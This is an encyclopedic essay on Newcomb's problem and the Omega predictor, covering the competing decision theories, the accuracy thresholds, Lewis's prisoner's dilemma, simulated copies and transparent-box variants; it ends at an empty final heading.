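# Omega and the idealised predictor in decision theory: agents who model one another, and the limits of the model

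## Newcomb's problem and the predictor called Omega

In decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, Omega is an imagined being that predicts an agent's choice and acts on the prediction before the agent chooses. Omega comes from Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a smaller sum behind. Philosophers have argued about the right choice since 1969. Some also think the predictor is a simplified version of a common kind of reasoner, one who acts on knowledge of how the agent makes decisions.

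### The problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002), and published it in 1969.

The agent faces two boxes and may take both or only the second. The agent knows that the first holds $1,000. The second holds either $1 million or nothing. Before the agent chooses, a being with a long record of correct predictions forecasts the choice. It puts the $1 million in the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves the second box empty if it expects the agent to take both. The agent knows these rules, the being knows that the agent knows them, and so on.

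| | The million is in the second box | The second box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Philosophers call the first option one-boxing and the other two-boxing. They usually describe the first box as transparent and the second as opaque. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original and that the change does not affect the structure of the case.

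Nozick's being is extremely good at predicting but not infallible. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, includes a restatement by Nozick in which the agent has "enormous confidence" in the being and a one-boxer will "almost certainly" find the million. Nozick did not much mind whether the being was God or a graduate student from another planet who measures brains. He added that it leaves the second box empty if it expects the agent to choose at random.

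He gave the being no name. "Omega" came decades later, from online writing on decision theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky used it in his blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, where Omega is a superintelligence from another galaxy that has been right all 100 times so far. Another blog post, *Decisions* (2008), was quoting his version by June of that year. According to *Omega*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion takes place, some writers take Omega to be a perfect predictor and others an almost perfect one. The difference matters because a perfect predictor makes two of the four outcomes in the table impossible, those paying $1,001,000 and $0, while an almost perfect one only makes them rare.

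### The case for each choice

The case for one-boxing is that nearly everyone who takes only the second box leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. An agent who wants money, and has no reason to think itself an exception, should therefore take only the second box.

The case for two-boxing is that the being has already either put the million in the second box or left it out, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not. Two-boxing is $1,000 better either way, so it dominates one-boxing.

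One response to the dominance argument is that it depends on how one draws the table. Schmidtz and Wright label the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken" instead. One-boxing then pays a million in the first column and nothing in the second, two-boxing pays $1,000 and $1,001,000, and neither row dominates. So the two sides need a reason to prefer one table, and the obvious candidate is that dominance reasoning works only when each column's probability is the same whichever act the agent picks.

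Nozick had considered that rule and rejected it because of cases like this one. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for the disease also inclines people towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player. Choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene, so the probability of the disease does vary with the act. Yet Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to take up baseball for that reason, since the son's career cannot change who his father is. Nozick held that what matters is whether the act influences the state of the world, and in Newcomb's problem it does not.

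Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) distinguishes Newcomb's problem from a parallel story, in which a gene causes both gum-chewing and a fatal illness, by asking what an agent would do beforehand. If the agent could bind itself irrevocably before the predictor examined it, even a committed two-boxer would bind itself to one-box, because the resolution would cause the million to be in the box. Nobody has a similar reason to swear off gum in advance, since no resolution alters anyone's genes. The cases therefore differ in structure, but this doesn't show that an agent who made no such resolution, and who now stands in front of the boxes, should leave the thousand behind.

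One-boxers also ask two-boxers why, if they are so rational, they are not rich. Yudkowsky's blog post quotes the best-known answer, by the philosopher James Joyce. Joyce's two-boxer admits that she would be better off if she were the type of person the predictor expects to refuse the thousand. She envies that person's options, but maintains that taking the thousand was right given the options she had. Yudkowsky replied that Omega responds only to the choice it foresees, however the agent reasons her way to it, and does not reward a type of person as it might reward a gene. A two-boxer who envies the one-boxer therefore envies a choice she was free to make. Much of the later dispute is about whether she is still free to make that choice after the prediction has been made.

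Nozick favoured taking both boxes but had little confidence that he had convinced anyone. He remarked that people divide almost evenly and that each side tends to find the other silly. Of the first 148 readers of *Scientific American* who wrote in, 89 would take one box and 37 both, while 17 thought the conditions impossible or contradictory and five proposed to cheat. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39 percent favoured two boxes and 31 percent favoured one. Two-boxers also disagree about their reasons. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, argue that the dominance principle behind the usual argument is false and defend two-boxing on other grounds.

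### What the decision theories recommend

Causal decision theory is the rule that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The choice does not affect what is in the second box, so the agent uses the same probability, q, that it contains the million when evaluating either act. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing $1,000,000q + $1,000, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes whatever q is.

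Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news to learn they had chosen, using probabilities conditional on that act. An agent who learns that they have taken only one box learns that it very probably contains a million. An evidential decision theorist therefore one-boxes, and does not need to believe that the choice affects the box's contents.

A newer group of theories evaluates whatever produces the act rather than the act itself. In functional decision theory, the agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, given that Omega's forecast depends on that same procedure. In updateless decision theory, the agent follows the policy (a complete plan that covers each thing it might observe) that would have looked best before it observed anything. Both theories lead to one-boxing. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an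 online encyclopaedia entry sympathetic to this approach, adds that proponents of the approach disagree with evidential decision theory when the agent can see into the second box.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

The evidential argument needs surprisingly little accuracy. Suppose that the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes. The expected values, conditional on each act, are:

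- One-boxing: p × 1,000,000
- Two-boxing: (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

One-boxing comes out ahead when 1,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. That is the same as

p > (1,000,000 + 1,000) / 2,000,000 = 0.5005.

One-boxing has the higher expected value even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At 90 percent accuracy, the figure Schmidtz and Wright use, one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000.

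The calculation treats the value of money as proportional to its amount. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand to the agent divided by the value of the million. If the thousand is worth a tenth as much to the agent as the million, the threshold rises to 0.55. Lewis also allows the predictor's reliability to differ between one-boxers and two-boxers, and takes the average of the two.

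A predictor can be "right 90 percent of the time" in several senses. Isaac Levi, as Schmidtz and Wright report, observed that the proportion of one-box forecasts that come true is not the probability of a one-box forecast given one-boxing. Suppose nine people in ten take one box, and a predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. It is right 90 percent of the time, but it also fills the second box for everybody. An agent who knows this learns nothing about the box from its own choice, so it should take both boxes under either the evidential or the causal rule. The evidential argument for one-boxing requires the second box to be more likely to be full given one-boxing than given two-boxing. The difference between these two probabilities, here called the predictor's discrimination, must exceed 0.001 with the standard sums, and it is zero for this predictor.

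A causal decision theorist would take both boxes whether the predictor's accuracy was 0.5005, 0.9 or 0.9999, so the two rules begin to disagree at the threshold.

### Omega as a stand-in for another reasoner

If Newcomb's problem still works with a predictor that is right only 51 percent of the time, it doesn't require a superintelligence. Omega can then be interpreted as a simplified stand-in for another reasoner who knows how you decide. Lewis made the classic argument for this interpretation using the prisoner's dilemma.

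In the usual story, the police hold two partners in crime separately and invite each to testify against the other. A prisoner who testifies while the partner keeps silent goes free, and the partner gets a long sentence. If both testify, both get medium sentences, and if neither does, both get short ones. Keeping silent counts as cooperating, and testifying counts as defecting. Lewis kept this structure but replaced the prison sentences with the sums of money from Newcomb's problem. Each player may take $1,000 (defect) or leave it (cooperate), and each receives $1 million if and only if the *other* leaves the $1,000. The other player could be an exact copy of the agent, in an identical room, having the same thoughts in the same order.

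| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, copy $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000, copy $0 | $1,000 each |

The agent's payoffs are the four from Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the forecast, and the same two arguments apply. Defecting earns the agent $1,000 more whatever the copy does. But an exact copy will do what the agent does, so their choices must match, and the agent gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and only $1,000 if both defect.

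Lewis then relaxes the requirement that the copy be exact. A copy of the agent in a copy of its predicament is one way of predicting what the agent will do. A less similar copy predicts less well, but the accuracy threshold is only 0.5005, and another person in the same position can serve as the copy. An ordinary prisoner's dilemma between two people who think somewhat alike is therefore already a Newcomb problem for each of them. Lewis used this result against philosophers who dismiss the puzzle because nothing like it happens, since prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". He was a two-boxer and would have defected even against a perfect copy. Schmidtz and Wright agree with him when the agent knows that its choice has no influence on its partner's. Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, sufficiently similar players cooperate.

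In game theory, a best response is the choice that gives a player the most, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities, such as cooperating with probability one third. In the table above, defection is the best response to either choice, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would gain $1,000. An agent facing its exact copy cannot switch alone, but the definition of equilibrium does not account for this.

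### What the stand-in assumes

Omega is simpler than any real reasoner in several respects, and a lesson drawn from Omega may depend on any of them.

- Omega is accurate. It is right always or nearly always, with one-boxers and two-boxers alike.
- Omega settles its forecast before the agent chooses. Lewis argued that the timing is inessential and that a later forecast would serve as well, provided the choice cannot affect it. An early forecast is just the most vivid way to make sure of that.
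- Knowledge runs one way. Omega can work out what the agent will do, and the agent cannot work out what Omega has forecast except by way of its own choice.
- Forecasting costs Omega nothing, in money, time or effort.
- Omega has no aims of its own. It follows the rule for filling the box and gains nothing from either outcome, so game theorists cannot treat it as a second player with best responses.
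- The agent knows all of this, and believes it.

The exact copy does not fully match this list. It is as accurate as a predictor can be, and nothing the agent does affects it. But it wants the money for itself, it understands the agent no better than the agent understands it, and the two may well choose at the same moment. Lewis's argument still holds for the copy because it requires only causal independence and predictions that discriminate slightly between the agent's possible choices. An argument that depends on Omega being indifferent, or on Omega finishing its forecast before anyone tries to forecast Omega, might not hold.

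## How a predictor could know what you will do

Nozick left open how his being makes its predictions, and the method doesn't change the payoffs. But it does determine how closely the prediction tracks the choice. Some decision theorists would take one box against one kind of predictor and both boxes against another that is equally accurate.

### Four ways to predict a choice

To compare methods, suppose that the agent had been going to choose differently, and ask what Omega would have forecast then.

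Omega could run a copy of the agent. It would build a duplicate, or a detailed enough model of the agent's decision process, show it the two boxes and see what it takes. If the process is deterministic and the copy receives the same inputs, the copy and the agent will make the same choice. If the agent were going to take both boxes, the copy would take both, and Omega would leave the second box empty. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) recovers the classical problem from a more general one by assuming such a predictor, which knows the agent's decision process and all its inputs and can therefore simulate it.

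Omega could also work out the choice from the agent's design without running anything. A programmer can read a program that does a million steps of pointless arithmetic and then outputs 42, and know the output without doing the arithmetic. Omega might similarly prove from a description of the agent's brain or code that it will take one box, much as some game-playing programs prove things about each other. An agent that was going to take both boxes would have had a different design or different inputs, and the proof would have failed. The forecast therefore follows the choice as closely as it would if Omega ran a copy of the agent.

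Human predictors mostly go by traits and past conduct. Hoang's example is a philosopher who has put Newcomb's problem to generations of students and has become good at guessing what the current ones will say. The blog post *Evidential Decision Theory and Mass Mind Control* describes a hypothetical predictor who has watched only one person play. That person was unusually philosophical, but their choice still helps a little in predicting the next player's. A predictor who uses this method might have made the same forecast even if the player had chosen differently. If a student talks herself into two-boxing at the last moment, that doesn't change her school record or her earlier opinions, so it doesn't change the philosopher's guess. But if she was going to two-box because she had always been a different sort of person, her record might have shown it.

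Finally, a predictor can ask what it would do in the agent's place. Lewis's two prisoners can predict each other this way if they think somewhat alike. Suppose one of them defects when he would otherwise have cooperated. If he changed his mind for a reason that both find persuasive, his partner probably expected him to defect. If he changed it because he was in a bad mood, his partner still expected him to cooperate. A predictor that relies on resemblance can therefore predict only the part of a choice that comes from what it has in common with the agent.

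A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still take both boxes. A different choice may well be a sign that the agent was different from the start, but an agent already facing the boxes cannot change what it was like then.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Evidential decision theorists need to know how strongly the choice indicates what is in the second box. Let a be the probability that the box is full given that the agent one-boxes, and b the probability that it is full given that the agent two-boxes. The expected values, conditional on each act, are:

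- One-boxing: a × 1,000,000
- Two-boxing: b × 1,000,000 + 1,000

One-boxing comes out ahead when

a − b > 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001.

The difference a − b is the predictor's discrimination. If Omega is right with the same probability p about one-boxers and two-boxers, then a is p, b is 1 − p, and the condition reduces to the threshold of 0.5005. If Omega's accuracy differs between the two groups, its overall accuracy does not determine a and b.

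The predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everybody has a and b both equal to 1, so its discrimination is zero. If nine people in ten take one box, it is still right 90 percent of the time. Out of 100 such players, the 90 one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 each and the 10 two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 each.

Even if we rule out such a predictor as cheating and require one that makes both kinds of forecast, a good track record still does not settle a and b, which is the difficulty Levi raised in *Newcomb's many problems* (1975). For example, a predictor might play 100,000 games and get 90 percent of its forecasts of each kind right, but forecast two-boxing only ten times. Schmidtz and Wright trace the use of conditional probabilities like a and b to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory pairs a table of how desirable each outcome is with a table of how probable each state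 is given each act.

| | Player takes one box | Player takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast is one box (second box full) | 89,991 | 9,999 |
| Forecast is both boxes (second box empty) | 1 | 9 |

Nearly all the one-boxers find the million, but so do 9,999 of the 10,008 two-boxers, or 99.91 percent. The discrimination is about 0.0009, just under what one-boxing needs to yield more money on average, and the two-boxers leave with about $112 more on average. If the same predictor had forecast two-boxing in half its games, and 90 percent of each kind of forecast had still been correct, its discrimination would have been 0.8 and the one-boxers would have left with far more than the two-boxers.

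Hoang replaces the accuracy figure with a measure of how much more Omega knows about the agent than she does. The agent is unsure what she will do and gives herself a probability p of taking one box. Omega has all her information and more. It assigns its own probability, ω, to her taking one box, then tosses a biased coin that fills the second box with probability ω. She does not know ω but has some idea how far it might be from p, and σ² is the variance of ω from her perspective.

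Once ω is fixed, the coin and her choice are independent, and each comes out in favour of one-boxing with probability ω. The probability that both do is therefore the average of ω², which equals p² + σ². Dividing by p gives the probability that the box is full given that she one-boxes:

a = p + σ²/p.

A similar calculation gives b = p − σ²/(1 − p), and subtracting one from the other gives

a − b = σ² / (p(1 − p)).

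Hoang proves that the expected reward given one-boxing is at least as high as that given two-boxing whenever this quantity is at least the small prize divided by the large one, here 0.001. Omega does not have to know much more than the agent does. If she thinks she is equally likely to do either, Omega's extra information only has to move its estimate that she will one-box to 52 percent for half of such agents and to 48 percent for the other half. If she already has all of Omega's information, σ² is zero and she should take both boxes. Omega might still look skilful in that case, because if she is 90 percent likely to one-box, the coin would match her choice 82 percent of the time.

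The theorem assumes that the two start from the same prior beliefs and that Omega's information includes all of hers. When each knows things the other does not, as is normal between people, Hoang expects the same pattern but does not prove it.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, go further and call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant to the paradox. They argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. In the one-boxer's game, Omega fixes the probability of each forecast given each choice, and the agent sets the probability of the choice. In the two-boxer's game, Omega fixes the probability of each forecast outright, and the agent chooses independently of it. An agent cannot play both games at once. If Omega is right more than half the time about each choice, the choice carries information about the forecast and is not independent of it,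 unless the agent is certain to choose one way. This is as true at 51 percent accuracy as at 100 percent. The original story does not specify which game the agent is playing.

That helps locate the ambiguity, but it probably doesn't dissolve the paradox. Most two-boxers claim only that their choice has no influence on the forecast, not that the two are statistically independent. In Nozick's example, the son's career is likewise evidence about his genes but has no influence on them. A common cause can correlate two things that do not affect each other, so a two-boxer can accept the one-boxer's probabilities and still take both boxes.

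Other philosophers think Newcomb's problem has a worse fault than missing probabilities. Maitzen and Wilson, who call themselves "no-boxers", argue that the conditions meant to define the problem lead to a regress. On their view it is ill-formed however reliable the predictor is, so supplying the probabilities would not help. Slezak (2013), in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, also rejects Levi's suggestion that the story just gives too little information. He thinks the problem's defining feature is the peculiar link between the choice and the contents of a box that somebody has already filled, and that realistic stand-ins such as common causes have distracted people from it. If he is right, a predictor that works by ordinary means does not pose Newcomb's problem. That would also weaken the argument that Omega can stand in for other people, who can predict only by ordinary means.

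### Whether the method should matter

Causal decision theorists do not care how Omega predicts, provided the choice has no effect on the forecast. Evidential decision theorists care only so far as the method affects how well the forecast distinguishes agents who will choose differently. For functional decision theorists, the method can determine which choice is right. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. If Omega predicts by computing the same function, its forecast depends on the function's output, just as the agent's act does. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It connects an agent with its exact copy even though neither affects the other.

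The philosopher William MacAskill objected to this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He pointed out that a predictor does not have to run the agent's algorithm or represent it. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, for example, it could predict from nationality. The prediction would then not seem to depend on the agent's decision function, so a functional decision theorist should take both boxes. Yet the case looks like an ordinary Newcomb problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares had presented one-boxing in Newcomb's problem as a main attraction of their theory.

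Suppose 100 Scots and 100 English people play, 90 of the Scots take one box, 90 of the English take both, and the predictor fills the second box for every Scot and nobody else.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Scots (second box full) | 90 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $1,001,000 each |
| English (second box empty) | 10 people, $0 each | 90 people, $1,000 each |
| Average over both nations | $900,000 | $101,000 |

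The predictor is right about 90 percent of one-boxers and 90 percent of two-boxers, and the average payoffs match the standard calculation for that accuracy. But within each nation the two-boxers do $1,000 better. A player who knows her own nationality, and knows that the predictor goes by it, learns nothing about the box from her own choice, so she should take both boxes under the evidential rule as well. Evidential and functional decision theory disagree only about players who do not know which trait the predictor uses or whether they have it. Such a player's choice is still evidence about the box, so an evidential decision theorist would one-box, while a functional decision theorist would two-box.

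MacAskill's case also challenges the argument that one-boxers are right because they end up rich. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's referee report *On Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares think one should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. But one-boxers also end up richer on average under the nationality predictor. A functional decision theorist can answer that these one-boxers are rich because they are Scottish, and that an English player would gain nothing by adopting a policy of one-boxing. That seems right to the extent that the policy does not affect the forecast. But it means that the wealth of one-boxers is not enough to show that they are right, because one also has to know how the predictor works.

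*FDT fails to get the answer Y&S want in most instances*, a reply to MacAskill, accepts much of this. It distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, where the choice is evidence about the box, from functional ones, where the forecast depends on the agent's decision function, and it suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to two-box in a problem that is only evidential. It adds that the nationality case may be less clear, because the Scots presumably one-box for some reason. If many of them one-box because they share a line of thought, then had that reasoning led to a different choice, other Scots would have behaved differently too, and the forecast might have changed. It is hard to say how strong this dependence is, and it could easily be too weak to change what the predictor does.

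MacAskill also thought it was arbitrary for a functional decision theorist's choice to depend so much on whether the causal route passes through another agent. In his example, a physical process such as a brain lesion tends to cause both one-boxing and the presence of the million, with no predictor involved. This is like the gene that causes both gum-chewing and illness, and a functional decision theorist would take both boxes. But if an intermediary looked at the lesion and filled the box accordingly, MacAskill thought that a functional decision theorist would want to one-box.

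The blogger Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, answered that MacAskill had the theory wrong. Heighn argues that the case involves no subjunctive dependence, so adding the intermediary changes nothing and the agent should two-box throughout. A later instalment, *The omnizoid Heighn FDT debate 5*, considers a predictor that does implement the agent's decision procedure. The recommendation would then switch to one-boxing, but Heighn sees nothing implausible in a switch at the point where dependence appears.

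This answers the charge of arbitrariness if there is a clear fact about when a predictor is working out the agent's decision function. A predictor that runs an exact copy of the agent plainly is, while one that glances at a passport plainly is not. The cases in between include a rough model that gets the main considerations right, a friend's sense of how the agent thinks, and a questionnaire about earlier decisions. Functional decision theorists need some way to say how much dependence each of these involves, and the dispute with MacAskill has not produced one that both sides accept. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory 1* concedes that the theory may have problems with its definitions and sketches a variant meant to avoid the difficulties MacAskill and Schwarz identified. The theory still has little academic support. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the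 blogger Bentham's Bulldog writes that one could count the academic decision theorists who accept it on one hand.

### The agent who might be the copy

Even a causal decision theorist might take a single box if Omega predicts by running a copy whose thoughts and surroundings are indistinguishable from the agent's. The agent then cannot tell whether it is the original, whose box Omega has already filled or left empty, or the copy, whose choice Omega will use to decide whether to fill the box. Bentham's Bulldog, who argues against functional decision theory, reports hearing this defence of one-boxing from many of that theory's supporters, but the reasoning uses only ordinary causation.

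Suppose that the odds of being the copy are even and that the agent cares about the real agent's money whichever of the two it is. If it is the copy, taking one box causes Omega to put in the million. If it is the original, taking both boxes gains $1,000. So the two acts compare as follows:

- Expected gain from one-boxing: 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $500,000
- Expected gain from two-boxing: 0.5 × 1,000 = $500

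Nothing here requires the choice to affect the past, since the copy chooses before Omega fills the box.

The argument requires the copy to care about the original's money, though. A copy that cares only about itself has no reason to earn the original a million if it expects Omega to switch it off after it answers. If it expects to enjoy its own simulated winnings, it has a reason to take both boxes, because it would get the extra thousand too. Defenders of the argument say that self-interest should extend to anyone with the same identity, including the person one is a simulation of, but this is a substantial claim about personal identity. Someone who would refuse to die in exchange for an atom-by-atom simulation of themselves evidently thinks that continuity matters as well, and might feel no more obligation to the original than to a stranger.

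Another objection is that Omega has to deceive the copy. In the usual story, Omega tells the agent that it has already made its prediction, which is false when the copy hears it. If the agent knows that Omega always tells the truth, it can conclude from the announcement that it is the original, so it no longer has even odds of being the copy. Omega could leave the announcement out of the simulation, but then the copy would face a different situation from the agent and might choose differently.

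Omega could instead say something true for both the simulation and the original, such as "either I am simulating you now, or I have already predicted your choice". But this changes the problem by warning the agent that it may be a simulation. The agent may then worry more about how long the simulation will last than about the boxes, and might try to withhold its answer if it did not want Omega to switch it off. A causal decision theorist who cares about the original would one-box in this version, but someone who still thinks two-boxing is correct in Newcomb's problem can fairly say that this is a different case. Predictors that do not use copies avoid the falsehood because they speak only to the agent. They only work out how the agent would react if it believed that the prediction was complete.

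Such predictors also raise a more serious objection, that accurate prediction may not require anybody to be in the copy's position. One can predict that a beginner will lose to a chess grandmaster without modelling a single move. If all humans took one box, Omega would need to know only that the agent was human. Defenders reply that people choose differently in Newcomb's problem and that their choices draw on a good deal of reasoning. A predictor that is almost never wrong would have to capture whatever separates one-boxers from two-boxers, and its model might closely resemble the person. But it does not follow that the model would be conscious. Omega needs only a yes-or-no answer, and it could get one by proving from the agent's design what the agent will choose, with no experience involved.

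If the model is not conscious, an agent that is sure of its own consciousness can infer that it is the original and take both boxes. An accurate model of that agent will follow the corresponding steps, output "I am conscious, so I am the original", and also choose both boxes. Omega then leaves the second box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000 even though it was right that it was not the model. A functional decision theorist would see this as a reason to one-box whether or not the agent might be the model, because the prediction depends on the agent's reasoning either way. A causal decision theorist would reply that the agent, being the original, did the best it could because the second box was already empty when it chose.

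The even odds come from counting one copy and one original, but the agent doesn't know how many copies Omega runs. With Newcomb's payoffs, the exact probability hardly matters. If c is the probability of being the copy, one-boxing is better when c × 1,000,000 exceeds (1 − c) × 1,000, that is, when c is greater than 1 in 1,001. Even at 1 percent, one-boxing is worth an expected $10,000 and two-boxing $990.

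In this calculation, a single copy's choice still decides the forecast. Suppose instead that Omega runs three copies and predicts the choice that most of them make. Each copy expects the other two to agree with each other, so changing its own choice would not change the forecast. If the agent takes the other copies' choices as given, as causal reasoning requires, it expects to gain nothing from one-boxing if it is a copy and $1,000 from two-boxing if it is the original. It should then take both boxes, even though the chance that it is a copy has risen to three in four.

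An agent that ignores this and credits every copy with the full reward makes a different mistake. Suppose Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $101. On tails it runs two copies of the agent to predict whether the agent would have paid on heads, and pays the agent $100 if the prediction is yes. A policy of paying loses 50 cents a game on average. But an agent that counts copies will think it has a two-thirds chance of being one of them, weigh two payments of $100 against one loss of $101, and pay. It has counted the $100 twice, though Omega pays it only once. To get the sum right, the agent has to treat the copies' choices as a single choice. Functional decision theorists recommend that anyway, and once the agent reasons this way, it no longer matters whether it might be a copy.

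## What must be stipulated when the agent learns the prediction

In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses without knowing what Omega has forecast, because the second box is opaque. If Omega announced its forecast first, some agents would use it to prove Omega wrong.

### The contrarian agent

A contrarian agent learns what somebody has predicted it will do and does something else. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) imagines a very simple one, a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes red when it receives the prediction "green", and green when it receives the prediction "red". Omega therefore cannot correctly tell the box which light it will flash.

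P is the forecast and A is the light the box shows, with green as 1 and red as 0. Omega is right if A = P, but the box is wired to show the colour that wasn't forecast, so A = 1 − P. Both equations hold only if P is 1/2, which corresponds to neither light.

The box is deterministic, and a beginner could write a program that behaves the same way. If Omega tells the box "green", both Omega and an onlooker who hears this can be certain that the box will flash red. But if Omega then corrects itself and tells the box "red", the box will flash green.

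People behave like this when surprising an opponent matters more to them than which option they end up with. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, thought this was common in cards, business, love and war. By his condition, an agent is contrarian if its bonus for choosing an option the opponent did not predict exceeds the difference in value between its best and worst options. Suppose a general values the northern road at 10, the southern road at 7 and surprise at 5. If the enemy expects him in the north, going north is worth 10 and going south 12. If the enemy expects him in the south, going north is worth 15 and going south 7. He therefore always takes the road the enemy does not expect.

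### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

A contrarian can cause the same trouble in Newcomb's problem if both boxes are transparent, because the agent sees whether the million is there before it chooses. Suppose Omega still follows the original rule, so that the second box is full exactly when the agent will in fact take only that box. The agent then learns the forecast by looking into the box. Its choice can depend on what it sees, so it has four possible policies.

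| Policy | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Consistent outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Takes one, as forecast | Takes one, contrary to forecast | One: $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | Takes both, contrary to forecast | Takes both, as forecast | One: $1,000 |
| One-box only if full | Takes one, as forecast | Takes both, as forecast | Two: $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| One-box only if empty | Takes both, contrary to forecast | Takes one, contrary to forecast | None |

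The first two agents ignore what they see, so Omega can treat them as it would in the original problem. The third takes only the one box if it is full and takes both if it is empty. Omega will be right about this agent whether it fills the box or leaves it empty, so the rule doesn't determine which it does. The fourth, the contrarian, takes both boxes if the box is full and only the one if it is empty, so Omega cannot follow the rule at all. More computing power would not help, since Omega may already know the agent's policy perfectly.

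Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) uses a different rule, which avoids both problems. Omega fills the box exactly when the agent *would* take one box on seeing it full. Omega might apply the rule by showing a copy of the agent a full box and watching what the copy does. Every policy specifies a single response to a full box, so the rule always determines whether Omega fills it.

Omega asks what the agent would do on seeing the box full. If Omega asked instead about an empty box, the results would differ for agents who respond to what they see.

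| Policy | Omega fills the box if the agent would one-box on seeing it full | Omega fills the box if the agent would one-box on seeing it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Full, takes one: $1,000,000 | Full, takes one: $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | Empty, takes both: $1,000 | Empty, takes both: $1,000 |
| One-box only if full | Full, takes one: $1,000,000 | Empty, takes both: $1,000 |
| One-box only if empty | Empty, takes one: $0 | Full, takes both: $1,001,000 |

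The contrarian does worst of all under Drescher's rule and best under the other. Stipulating only that Omega "predicts what the agent will do" therefore leaves the transparent-box problem incomplete. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, a post from the Effective Altruism Forum, lists further procedures. For example, Omega might simulate the agent's response to both states of the box, or simulate the second only if the first gives an inconsistent result. If it simulates both, it still needs a rule for agents who respond differently to each.

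### What Drescher's rule costs

Under Drescher's rule, Omega predicts part of the agent's policy, and no longer predicts the act the agent will actually perform. Omega predicts that the contrarian in the last row of the table would take both boxes on seeing a million, so it leaves the second box empty. The contrarian then takes one box. Someone who saw only the boxes and the choice would think Omega had made a mistake, but the prediction was about a full box, and the contrarian never saw one. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* points out that an agent who sees the box empty can take either one box or two without contradicting the predictor.

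Mistakes can also go unnoticed. If Omega leaves the box empty for an agent who would have left the thousand behind on seeing a million, it has forecast wrongly, even if the agent then takes both boxes in disappointment. Observers can check a forecast only if it leads Omega to fill the box. An agent who finds the box empty may sincerely insist that they would have taken only that box had it been full, and Omega can reply only by citing its record with people who did see the million.

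The rule also assumes that there is a fact about what the agent would do in a situation it may never meet. This is true of a computer program, which can be run with "the box is full" as its input. It is less clear for a person, who may have no settled disposition if they have never thought about the problem. A predictor who relies on traits and past conduct has also probably never seen the person turn down a thousand dollars in plain view. Drescher's Omega is therefore a better model of a predictor that reads source code than of an acquaintance who judges character well.

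The change from acts to policies also affects what the decision theories recommend. A causal decision theorist who sees a full box takes both boxes. So does an evidential decision theorist, since the choice gives no evidence about contents the agent can already see. Omega foresees this and leaves the box empty, so both get $1,000. An updateless decision theorist has a policy of taking only that box on seeing it full, and gets the million. A two-boxer can answer that anyone who sees $1,001,000 and takes only $1,000,000 gives up $1,000 for nothing. This objection is harder to dismiss than the same objection with opaque boxes, because the agent has no doubt about what it is giving up. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he expects the traveller to pay him afterwards.

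Writers usually allow Omega a small chance of error when the agent learns the prediction. If Omega were perfect, it would be impossible for an agent who sees a full box to take both boxes. Applying the evidential rule to that option would then require conditioning on an event of probability zero, and standard probability theory leaves such conditional probabilities undefined.

### Other ways to keep the story consistent

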